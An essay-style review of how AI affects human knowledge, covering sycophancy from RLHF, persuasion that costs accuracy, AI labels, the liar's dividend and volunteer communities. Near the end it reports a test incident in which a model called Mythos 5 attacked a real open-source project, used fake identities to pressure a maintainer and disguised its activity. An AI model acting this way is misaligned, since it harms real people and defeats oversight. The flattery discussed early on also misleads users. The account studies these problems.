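Much of this behaviour probably comes from the way developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a chatbot's replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to get higher predicted ratings. Unless the raters check the facts, the process cannot distinguish a reply that people like because it is true from one they like because it agrees with them.

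Training can turn raters' mild preference for flattery into constant flattery by a chatbot. If raters choose the flattering reply over the frank one in 60 of 100 comparisons, a chatbot that always gives the reply most raters prefer will flatter in all 100. Actual training is less extreme because developers also reward other things, but it pushes in the same direction. In a letter quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals".

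This also explains why the agreement looks like care. People who care about us often take our side and tell us our feelings make sense, so raters reward replies that do the same. A supervisor who praises a bad chapter out of kindness wants the student to feel better, but a chatbot can produce the same praise without anyone, including its developer, wanting the user to hear it.

Humphreys (2025), in *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, asks whether combining many people's preferences in training can produce a kind of collective epistemic vice, even though the model is not an agent that could be blamed. Humphreys's *AI’s Epistemic Harm* also links reinforcement learning to collective bias. This helps explain why adding more raters doesn't solve the problem. In a large group, individual mistakes from misreading a reply or being tired tend to cancel out, but a preference that nearly all the raters share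 remains. The chatbot can then become very biased even if no single rater is.

One proposed remedy is to draw on a wider range of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs* (2025) argues that pluralism in this kind of training has epistemic and ethical advantages. Pluralism should help with assumptions specific to one culture or profession, but it would help less with sycophancy, because people from very different backgrounds may all enjoy hearing that they are right. To reduce sycophancy, developers would have to reward something other than immediate approval, such as how well users answer questions on the subject a week later.

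### Persuasion at the cost of accuracy

Sycophantic systems leave people's opinions where they were or strengthen them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined systems instructed to change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked about a political issue with one of 19 models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with that position moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also used AI to fact-check 466,769 claims the models made, and validated the AI against professional fact-checkers.

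Of the claims, 81 per cent were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most effective instruction, which told a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. With the facts instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

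These figures imply that a person who talked to the fact-heavy version heard at least 15 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones, while a person who talked to another version heard at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones. A listener who can't tell which claims are false has more reason to doubt each claim in the first conversation, though someone who cared only about the number of truths might still prefer it. The experiments did not test which claims people believed.

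Training had a similar effect. When the researchers selected replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, open-source models became 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

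The false claims were probably a by-product of the attempt to persuade, not the reason it worked. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Another training method, imitating persuasive conversations, made models more accurate without clearly changing how persuasive they were. So developers may be able to make a persuasive system accurate by also rewarding accuracy. These results fit the finding from the conspiracy experiments that facts and arguments account for most of the persuasion.

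Persuasion has remained important since these tests, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicates. But the tests cannot show whether a system's aims matter apart from its accuracy, because the more persuasive versions were also less accurate. Answering that question requires a case in which everything a system tells people is true.

### True examples that mislead

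Batista and Griffiths came close to creating such a case. They first worked out what would happen to a perfectly rational user. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". The person guesses the first rule and asks for another example. If the examples are random, one that goes up by two is, say, ten times more likely under the first rule. Seeing 8-10-12 should then raise the person's confidence in that rule from 50 to 91 per cent, and a second such example to 99.

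But if the system picked those examples *because* they fit the guess, they provide no evidence for it. The user would have seen the same examples whichever rule was true. The user treats data drawn from their own hypothesis as if it came from the true process. Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of such users gets no closer to the truth on average, even as each of them becomes more certain. This happens even without wishful thinking, as long as users mistakenly assume that the system chose its examples without regard to their guess.

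The researchers tested the idea with 557 people online, using GPT-5.1. Participants started with the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They received a new example between rounds, and the researchers varied how the AI chose these examples.

| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
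|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's usual behaviour, with no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The examples fitted the true rule, so the usual chatbot told people nothing false about the numbers, but they still did worse with it. Flattery was not the cause either. A fifth group talked to a version that praised their thinking, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule.

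Examples chosen to contradict a guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because they did not contradict enough. The researchers' example, 2-8-14, rules out "goes up by two" but still goes up in equal steps. The difference between contradicting and confirming examples was not statistically significant. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, so the change in confidence for that group is less certain. The large difference in discovery between the random list and the usual chatbot is the firmest result.

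GPT-5.1 is more recent than the models in the other experiments, but OpenAI has since replaced it, so the result shows that a capable model can mislead people with true examples, but not how often the newest models do. People also care less about a number puzzle than about their politics or their marriage, and may respond differently to examples on those subjects.

### What would settle the question

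The number experiment is strong evidence that accurate statements are not enough, because it also matters which ones a system selects. But it does not show that inquiry needs goodwill. For this simple puzzle, the most helpful source was a fixed list of numbers, which had no aims and ignored what the user thought.

Selecting truths at random would not work for most real questions. A patient who asked about a drug and received ten random truths about it might learn the colour of the tablets but nothing about the side effects. A person or an AI system has to choose what the patient needs to know, and that choice depends on its purpose.

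A better test would compare two AI systems limited to the same list of checked statements about a drug. Researchers would train one to choose statements that help people answer questions correctly a month later, and the other to choose statements that make people rate the conversation highly. A separate group would talk to each system, and a third group would read an ordinary leaflet made from the same list. Everyone would then answer questions about the drug, including some about side effects they had not asked about, and say how sure they were of each answer.

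If both systems left people equally well informed, that would strongly support the view that an accurate instrument is enough. If people learned more from the first system, its aim would matter even though the second was just as accurate. Comparing both systems with the leaflet would show whether either was better than a source that does not adapt to the reader.

Even if the first system clearly did better, that would not show that it cared about anyone. A system with the same training and no feelings would choose the same statements, and its users would learn just as much. The creationist's pupils likewise learn as much about evolution as they would from a teacher who believed in it. The difference might appear only if the school dropped evolution from the syllabus, because a teacher who believed in it and cared whether the pupils knew it would have a reason to object and the creationist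 would not.

Researchers could put AI systems under similar pressure. They could take two that choose equally well in the first test, start rewarding both for pleasing users, and measure how quickly each begins to leave out the side effects. If one kept telling patients what they needed to know, users would have good reason to prefer it, whether or not anyone called the difference goodwill.

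## Does falling trust harm inquiry or correct it?

A patient who can't tell which AI systems leave out side effects has good reason to trust all of them less. One view is that this suspicion corrects a mistake, because more of what people read and watch is now unreliable and they should believe less of it. The opposing view is that suspicion spreads from bad sources to honest ones, and that people end up knowing less than if they had kept trusting. Both views predict that trust will fall, so a survey that asks only how much people trust the news can't show which is right.

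### What each view predicts

The views differ over whether people will still be able to tell true claims from false ones. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, measure this ability with a "discernment gap", the average believability rating people give true claims minus the average they give false ones. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, describe two ways people may respond to a warning. Those who respond with "careful verification" will believe false claims less and true claims at least as much as before, while "heuristic scepticism", which means doubting whatever carries the warning, will lead people to believe both less.

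Suppose a reader believes 70 per cent of true stories and 20 per cent of false ones, a gap of 50 points. If growing suspicion lowers these figures to 68 and 5, the gap widens to 63 points and the reader has become better at telling true stories from false ones. If it lowers them to 50 and 15, the gap shrinks to 35 points and the reader has become worse at it.

A change to 60 and 10 is harder to judge. The gap is still 50 points, but the reader believes fewer stories, both true and false. That could be the right response if more stories are now fake and the new fakes look just like true reports. But the reader still rejects true stories they would once have believed, so even reasonable suspicion can do harm.

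### Why reasonable suspicion can be costly

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, develop this point for social media, where AI may have helped write any message. They argue that people tend to trust such messages less. This is sometimes justified, but it can also discriminate against an honest writer and do them an epistemic injustice. Readers usually can't tell which case they face, so they risk being gullible if they trust as much as before and unjust if they trust everyone less.

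Readers can take a middle option and lower their trust only as far as the evidence warrants. Honest writers would still get less credit than they deserve, as with the pool of reports diluted by guesses, but without prejudice this is not an injustice in Fricker's sense. The charge of injustice is more convincing when suspicion falls on particular people, such as someone whose formal sentences in a second language remind readers of a chatbot. Readers form such suspicions even without being told anything about how a text was written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies these suspicions in reviews on Amazon, where buyers often cannot verify who or what wrote a book.

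*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues more broadly that highly persuasive but unreliable AI takes away people's warrant for beliefs they reached through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. In a standard example, a wall looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, if machines can produce a convincing case for anything, finding a case convincing is no longer much of a reason to accept its conclusion.

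Suppose people can find a convincing argument for 80 per cent of true conclusions but only 20 per cent of false ones. Someone who starts out undecided and hears a convincing argument should then be 80 per cent sure of its conclusion. If AI raises these figures to 95 and 90 per cent, they should be only 51 per cent sure. They are right to be less confident, but convincing arguments now barely help them find out what is true.

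The result depends on AI helping people argue for false conclusions more than for true ones, so greater persuasiveness alone is not enough to support it. If AI made only true conclusions easier to argue for, a convincing argument would be better evidence than before. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna considers some worries about persuasive AI overblown, citing research that found it roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts. McKenna is more concerned that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments".

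The newsletter article *Believe Me* describes a more recent study in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than professional fundraisers and elite debaters. The humans caught up only when the researchers limited the systems to replies of human length and speed. This suggests that the systems won partly by saying more, which they could also do for a false conclusion. But in the conspiracy experiments, AI became much less persuasive without facts and arguments, so the truth probably still has some advantage.

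*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also warns that motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards the conclusion one wants, could increase. People who know that a machine could have written any argument have an excuse to dismiss the unwelcome ones. If they use it selectively, they will become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting errors.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

Suspicion can fall on people who are being honest. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. This happened however the disclosure was worded, whether it was voluntary or compulsory, and even when participants already knew about the AI use. The study comprised 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.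 The tasks ranged from writing messages to analysing data and making art, and the people disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust mainly by legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. Losing trust could be sensible if AI had made the work worse, but a lack of legitimacy is different from evidence that it did. The experiments measured trust in the person, so they can't show whether participants became better at distinguishing good work from bad.

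Their effect on honesty is more worrying. In an article for the University of Arizona, the researchers write that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes their AI use. Suppose exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does. A person who cares only about being trusted then does better to hide their AI use whenever the chance of exposure is less than half. If many people reason this way, those who disclose will mostly be scrupulous, and readers will be penalising the people who told them the truth. The penalty may fade as AI use becomes ordinary, but nobody yet knows.

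The effect of AI labels on trust also depends on the setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures of AI use in news lower trust.

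### What an AI label does to true and false claims

Studies of labelled headlines come closer to measuring discernment because they include both true and false claims. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, some participants saw no labels, some saw a label on every AI-written headline, and others saw labels on only half of them. In one condition, the researchers also labelled human-written headlines as AI-generated.

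Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Lin and Zhang call this heuristic scepticism. The effect was modest, about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", according to Medindia. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

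The second experiment helps explain the result. The researchers gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated". In the weakest version, AI had only improved an article's style, and in the strongest it had chosen the topic and written everything. The Decoder reports that people were sceptical only when they read the strongest definition or none at all, so readers who see an unexplained label seem to assume the most extreme case. That assumption will often be wrong, and journalists who use AI to tidy their sentences will lose credibility because of it.

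In an experiment with 433 people in China, Lin and Zhang found that labeling posts as AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and misleading posts more credible. Each participant read eight posts about health and food, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four were misleading, and some carried a red label saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The result fit neither of the patterns that Lin and Zhang set out to test.

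One possible explanation is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that pilot participants found fairly credible and misleading posts that they found fairly implausible. A reader who lost confidence in both judgements would move both ratings towards the middle. If that happened, the label worked like the red light on the wall and narrowed the discernment gap from both sides. But the study used only eight posts, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

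Labels may also fail to protect people from persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages changed the views of more than 1,500 participants by almost 10 percentage points on average (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*). They were just as persuasive when labelled as AI-generated, even though most participants believed the label. So people can rate labelled content as less accurate and still be influenced by it.

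### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is what a liar gains when people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who introduced the term, expected this gain to grow as the public learned about deepfakes. The reason, according to an essay from the Brennan Center, is that people who know fakes are realistic have more reason to believe a politician who claims that a real recording is fake.

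Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing statement. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, while the other blamed political opponents.

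When participants had read about the scandal, the two kinds of claim increased support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who got no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim. The claims increased support even among the other party's supporters. When participants had watched a video, the claims usually made no difference, though the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

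These lies also appear to have damaged knowledge. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44 per cent of people who saw no response from the politician believed that the politician had made the statement, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who saw a false denial. Earlier experiments, with vaguer questions, had found no clear change. In none of the experiments did false denials lower trust in the media compared with no response, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the damage.

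The experiments are weaker evidence that the current fear of fakes is to blame. In one of them, claiming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, but its advantage over a simple denial was not statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may have gained just as much in the past. Plain denials may also work better than they used to because people have heard so much about fakes.

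A later experiment suggests that video may no longer offer much protection. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes a study from early 2024 in which 182 people, mostly German students, watched a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7, and the video from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated).

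| | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video seems manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Video seems manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

These differences are large, but they come partly from the harm an apology does by admitting that the politician was drunk at work. Without a group that got no response, we can't tell how much the lie itself helped. The ratings of the videos are more informative. The claim made people think the first video was probably fake. It left them close to the midpoint ("undecided") on the second, which may be enough for a guilty politician. As in the earlier experiments, lying did not reduce trust in the media.

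In court, a false claim that evidence is fake can help the defence even if it never persuades the judges. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers trials at the International Criminal Court, where a commander might respond to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone had cloned the voice. The prosecution may then have to find experts and spend months proving that the recording is genuine, much as Mann had to spend time defending sound research.

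### Warnings that also reduce belief in true news

If knowing about fakes helps liars, teaching people about fakes could make things worse. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and co-authors, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation in three online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three interventions reduced belief in false claims, but they also made accurate information seem less credible.

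A warning can do this and still widen the discernment gap. Suppose that, after a warning, our reader believes 10 per cent of false stories instead of 20, and 68 per cent of true ones instead of 70. The gap grows from 50 to 58 points. But if the reader sees 950 true stories and 50 false ones, they now believe 5 fewer false stories and 19 fewer true ones. The warning may still be worthwhile if believing a false story does much more damage than disbelieving a true one. It is more likely to do good on an anonymous message board, where false stories are common, than in a respected newspaper. In a talk, Hoes (2026) suggested teaching people to recognise trustworthy content as an alternative to warnings.

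Warnings about misinformation don't have to make people doubt true claims. Guo and colleagues used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to identify the persuasion strategies that misinformation relies on, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. In an experiment with 749 American adults, they taught some participants these strategies and reminded some of that group that a claim can use such a strategy and still be true. Each participant then rated 7 true and 13 false claims from 1 to 7. Those who had received both the lesson and the reminder rated true claims just as highly as those who had received neither.

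The briefing did not do much good either. The discernment gap grew by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. On claims about unfamiliar topics it grew by 0.42 points, which was. This is encouraging because people most need help when they know little about a subject.

The reminder made a bigger difference in a parallel test in which AI models rated the claims. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the strategies without the reminder, its discernment gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points on claims it had no reliable information about, because it rated true claims lower. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96 points. People given the strategies without the reminder did not become more cynical about true claims, so the model is a poor guide to how people behave. But the test shows that the same lesson can improve or damage judgement depending on a sentence or two of explanation.

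The table compares what happened to belief in true and false claims in the experiments that measured both.

| Intervention | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on headlines (Altay and Gilardi) | Less belief | Less belief |
| AI label on science posts (Lin and Zhang) | Less belief | More belief |
| Fact-checks, tips and news coverage (Hoes and colleagues) | Less belief | Less belief |
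| Briefing on persuasion strategies (Guo and colleagues) | No change | Small, uncertain decrease |

Suspicion reduced belief in true claims in three of the four cases, which supports the fear that it spreads. But these studies lasted minutes, and participants had to judge claims the researchers chose. Outside an experiment, suspicious people can also look for a better source.

### Less trust and more reading

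A field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, suggests that some people do this (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*). In February and March 2025, 17,199 of the newspaper's readers took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were made by AI. The other asked in which countries similar pictures were taken.

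On average, people answered only 28 per cent of the AI quiz's questions correctly, when guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent. Afterwards, their worry about misinformation was about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and they trusted the news less. The fall in trust was 0.1 standard deviations in the working paper, but 0.05 in slides that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. Trust fell for every outlet and platform in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself.

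Yet people who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days. This effect faded within weeks, but after five months roughly 4 per cent of subscribers in the comparison group had cancelled, compared with 3 per cent of those who took the AI quiz. Campante and colleagues suggest this happened because people choose a news source by comparing it with the alternatives. If AI makes a good newspaper slightly less reliable and everything else much less reliable, readers should trust the newspaper less than before but have more reason to use it.

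If that explanation is right, falling trust corrected people's choice of source. But the survey answers don't show that readers became especially suspicious of the worst sources. Trust in the tabloid *Bild* fell more than twice as far as trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* on the researchers' scale, but the falls were about the same size after adjusting for how much readers' answers varied. Readers seem to have trusted everything a little less and then turned to the newspaper they already trusted most.

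About 94 per cent of the participants were already subscribers, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. The experiment therefore shows little about people who have no trusted outlet to return to. It also did not test whether anyone became better at telling true stories from false ones, and subscribers could have visited the site more often while believing less of what it reported.

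The drop in trust may not have persisted either. When the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, they found no effect of the quiz on trust or on concern about misinformation. That is reassuring about a single quiz, but people see reminders about AI fakes all the time. The effects of repeated reminders could add up, or people could get used to them.

The liar's dividend experiments found that belief in true stories can fall while trust in the media stays the same. Here, trust fell while use of a reliable newspaper rose. So a change in trust doesn't reliably indicate a change in what people believe or read, or vice versa.

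### Labels and proof of origin

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, with four months' grace for systems already on the market. People who publish deepfakes must also visibly disclose them, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. These labels are only limited help to readers deciding what to believe, because they describe how someone made an image or a text, not whether it is accurate. Readers can still be misled by an untouched photograph with a false caption, and they may wrongly dismiss an accurate chart because it was made with AI.

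Altay and Gilardi therefore recommend that platforms label false AI content as false. Gilardi told blue News (2024) that it makes more sense to distinguish problematic content from unproblematic content than to single out AI. Such labels would target the right content, but someone would have to decide what is false, which takes time and brings back the danger of censorship. An AI label is easier to apply because no one has to make that decision.

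Labels can also change how people see unlabelled images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with images made or altered using AI. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. When an image was labelled, people's belief that the events shown had happened fell by 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled images became slightly more believable, by about a fifth as much, which helps genuine photographs but also helps fakes that escaped labelling.

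Platforms leave many deepfakes unlabelled. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube about topics such as elections and public health. Platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. If the effects that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured applied there, labelling would make 33 of every 100 deepfakes less believable by 0.27 standard deviations and the other 67 more believable by about 0.05. On average, deepfakes would become less believable by about 0.05 standard deviations. Labels would therefore do a little good overall, but they would also help the makers of the deepfakes that platforms miss.

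Proof of origin relies instead on a record that a camera or editing program attaches to a file, showing where the file came from and how it has been changed since. This could reduce the liar's dividend, because a politician can't easily dismiss a video as a deepfake if its record shows that it came from a camera. But the record must still be attached when the file reaches the viewer. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content from ten AI tools to platforms, with standard signals of its origin attached. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of these uploads and commonly removed the signals. If platforms also remove records from cameras, honest people will lose their proof of where their videos came from.

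Proof of origin could also harm honest people if it works well. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 recordings are genuine, and that fakes never carry valid proof. If a tenth of genuine recordings carry proof, 810 genuine recordings and 100 fakes lack it, so a recording without proof is still 89 per cent likely to be genuine. If nine tenths carry proof, only 90 genuine recordings and the same 100 fakes lack it, and the figure falls to 47 per cent. If a hotel cleaner then recorded a guest's harassment on an old phone that couldn't attach proof, viewers would be reasoning correctly if they doubted her more because most other people's phones could.

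Another approach is to show readers what a claim depends on. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested indicators of how well sourced a text is. Without them, participants could not reliably tell true statements from invented ones, and they may have relied on how professional the writing sounded. The indicators helped them tell the two apart much more than an AI label did. The method does not catch every error, since a widely repeated misconception can still look well sourced. But unlike an AI label, it gives readers some evidence about the claim itself. An honest writer without an institution can sometimes supply that evidence by linking to a document or naming a witness.

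### Measuring discernment over time

Researchers could settle more of this by following the same people for a year or two. They could show some participants regular warnings about AI fakes, show others indicators of how well sourced a text is, and show the rest neither. Every few months, all participants would judge a fresh set of claims about unfamiliar subjects. The researchers would report belief in true claims, belief in false claims, and trust separately. The share of false claims should be close to what people normally encounter, since a mostly false set would overstate the benefits of suspicion.

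Participants should also be free to look things up, as newspaper readers are, and to answer "I don't know". Some people respond to doubt by checking and others by giving up, and both groups might report the same low trust in a survey. Only the second group would keep answering "I don't know" to questions they could have settled in five minutes.

The researchers who ran the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment have run a second trial that could have answered part of the question. According to its public registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the trial involved about 150,000 subscribers, some of whom got access to an article and a quiz on spotting deepfake videos. The main outcomes are site visits and subscriptions. A short test a few months later, using real and fake videos they had not seen before, would have shown whether the lesson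 also improved readers' judgement.

The test should include genuine recordings from unknown people, such as the hotel cleaner. If suspicious readers reject more fakes a year later and still believe recordings like hers about as often as before, their suspicion has corrected a mistake. If they reject her recording too and believe only what an established newspaper confirms, they may be deceived less often, but they will learn about the harassment only if a newspaper decides to investigate it.

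## Does AI drive people out of shared intellectual work?

A newspaper can pay a reporter to look into the hotel cleaner's recording. Elsewhere, unpaid volunteers do much of the checking. Strangers answer questions on forums, researchers review one another's papers, and programmers maintain free software that millions of people use. If they stop, everyone who relied on them will know less. AI could drive them away by deceiving them or by giving them too much to check. They might also leave without feeling wronged, because the people they used to help now ask AI instead.

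### Covert comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the successful commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there to test how persuasive they were. Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses this archive, which holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, although The Decoder gives a total of 1,783 for the experiment.

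The researchers used one language model to infer a poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and passed the results to the models that wrote some of the comments. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the forum's volunteer moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the characters these accounts played, including a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a male survivor of statutory rape who described what had happened to him at 15. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, and the researchers had not asked the moderators, who would have refused permission. The researchers had also switched to personalised arguments without first consulting the university's ethics commission.

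Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, while 46 per cent referred to a social group or to the reader's own background. The second figure is less informative, because just mentioning teenagers was enough for a comment to count. The accounts did well by the forum's own measure, each earning a publicly reported total of 6 to 12 deltas.

Posters could still judge many of these arguments on their merits. But they learned less from a comment the more it depended on an invented personal history. For example, someone who wanted to know how a survivor of abuse sees a question got an answer that didn't come from one.

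The moderators heard about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They complained to the university and told the forum's users on 26 April. The ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised to coordinate with communities before future studies, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media ran a story titled *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*. The researchers then apologised, promised not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

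Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory on online communities, thought the study had harmed the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes her asking whether people will trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. One commenter on the article wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if AI comments became common, because they change their mind only when they feel they are talking to a person. Another thought this trust had been misplaced from the start.

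The second reader has a point, since anyone could have run such accounts without admitting it. But when a real survivor now describes such an experience on the forum, readers will know a machine could have written it.

These reactions show anger and worry, but not that anyone left. To find that out, someone would have to count how often regular commenters posted before and after 26 April and compare the change with that among regulars on similar forums.

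### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI model deceived a community without instructions to do so, whereas in Zurich people had made that decision. It happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those 17 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

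In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a free software project unrelated to the test. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it in a secure environment.

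The institute found that the incident caused no real-world harm, but that outcome depended on volunteers who stayed alert and gave their time. The conditions were also unusual, because the institute had switched off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve by the intended route. The institute has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, so we can't tell from this incident how often maintainers face this kind of pressure.

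The incident does show that a model can treat a real volunteer as part of an exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed it in simulation and found that the model often described the maintainer as simulated, for poor reasons. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

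The investigators then edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person when asked directly, but it still attacked in every sample they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

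Six of the seven models that the investigators tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did was clearest in Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

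Maintainers can't test everything they receive, so they also consider who sent it and who else supports it. Fake accounts make that evidence unreliable because they look like independent supporters, much as McLaughlin's invented professor looked like a second witness. A project could protect itself by accepting code only from people its maintainers already know. That would keep out impostors, but also newcomers who might have taken over the project in five years, so the community could shrink even if no current members left.

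### More than people can check

Deception requires someone or something to set up a false identity. Volunteers can also burn out from having to handle too much material that people submit openly, whether or not those people mean harm.

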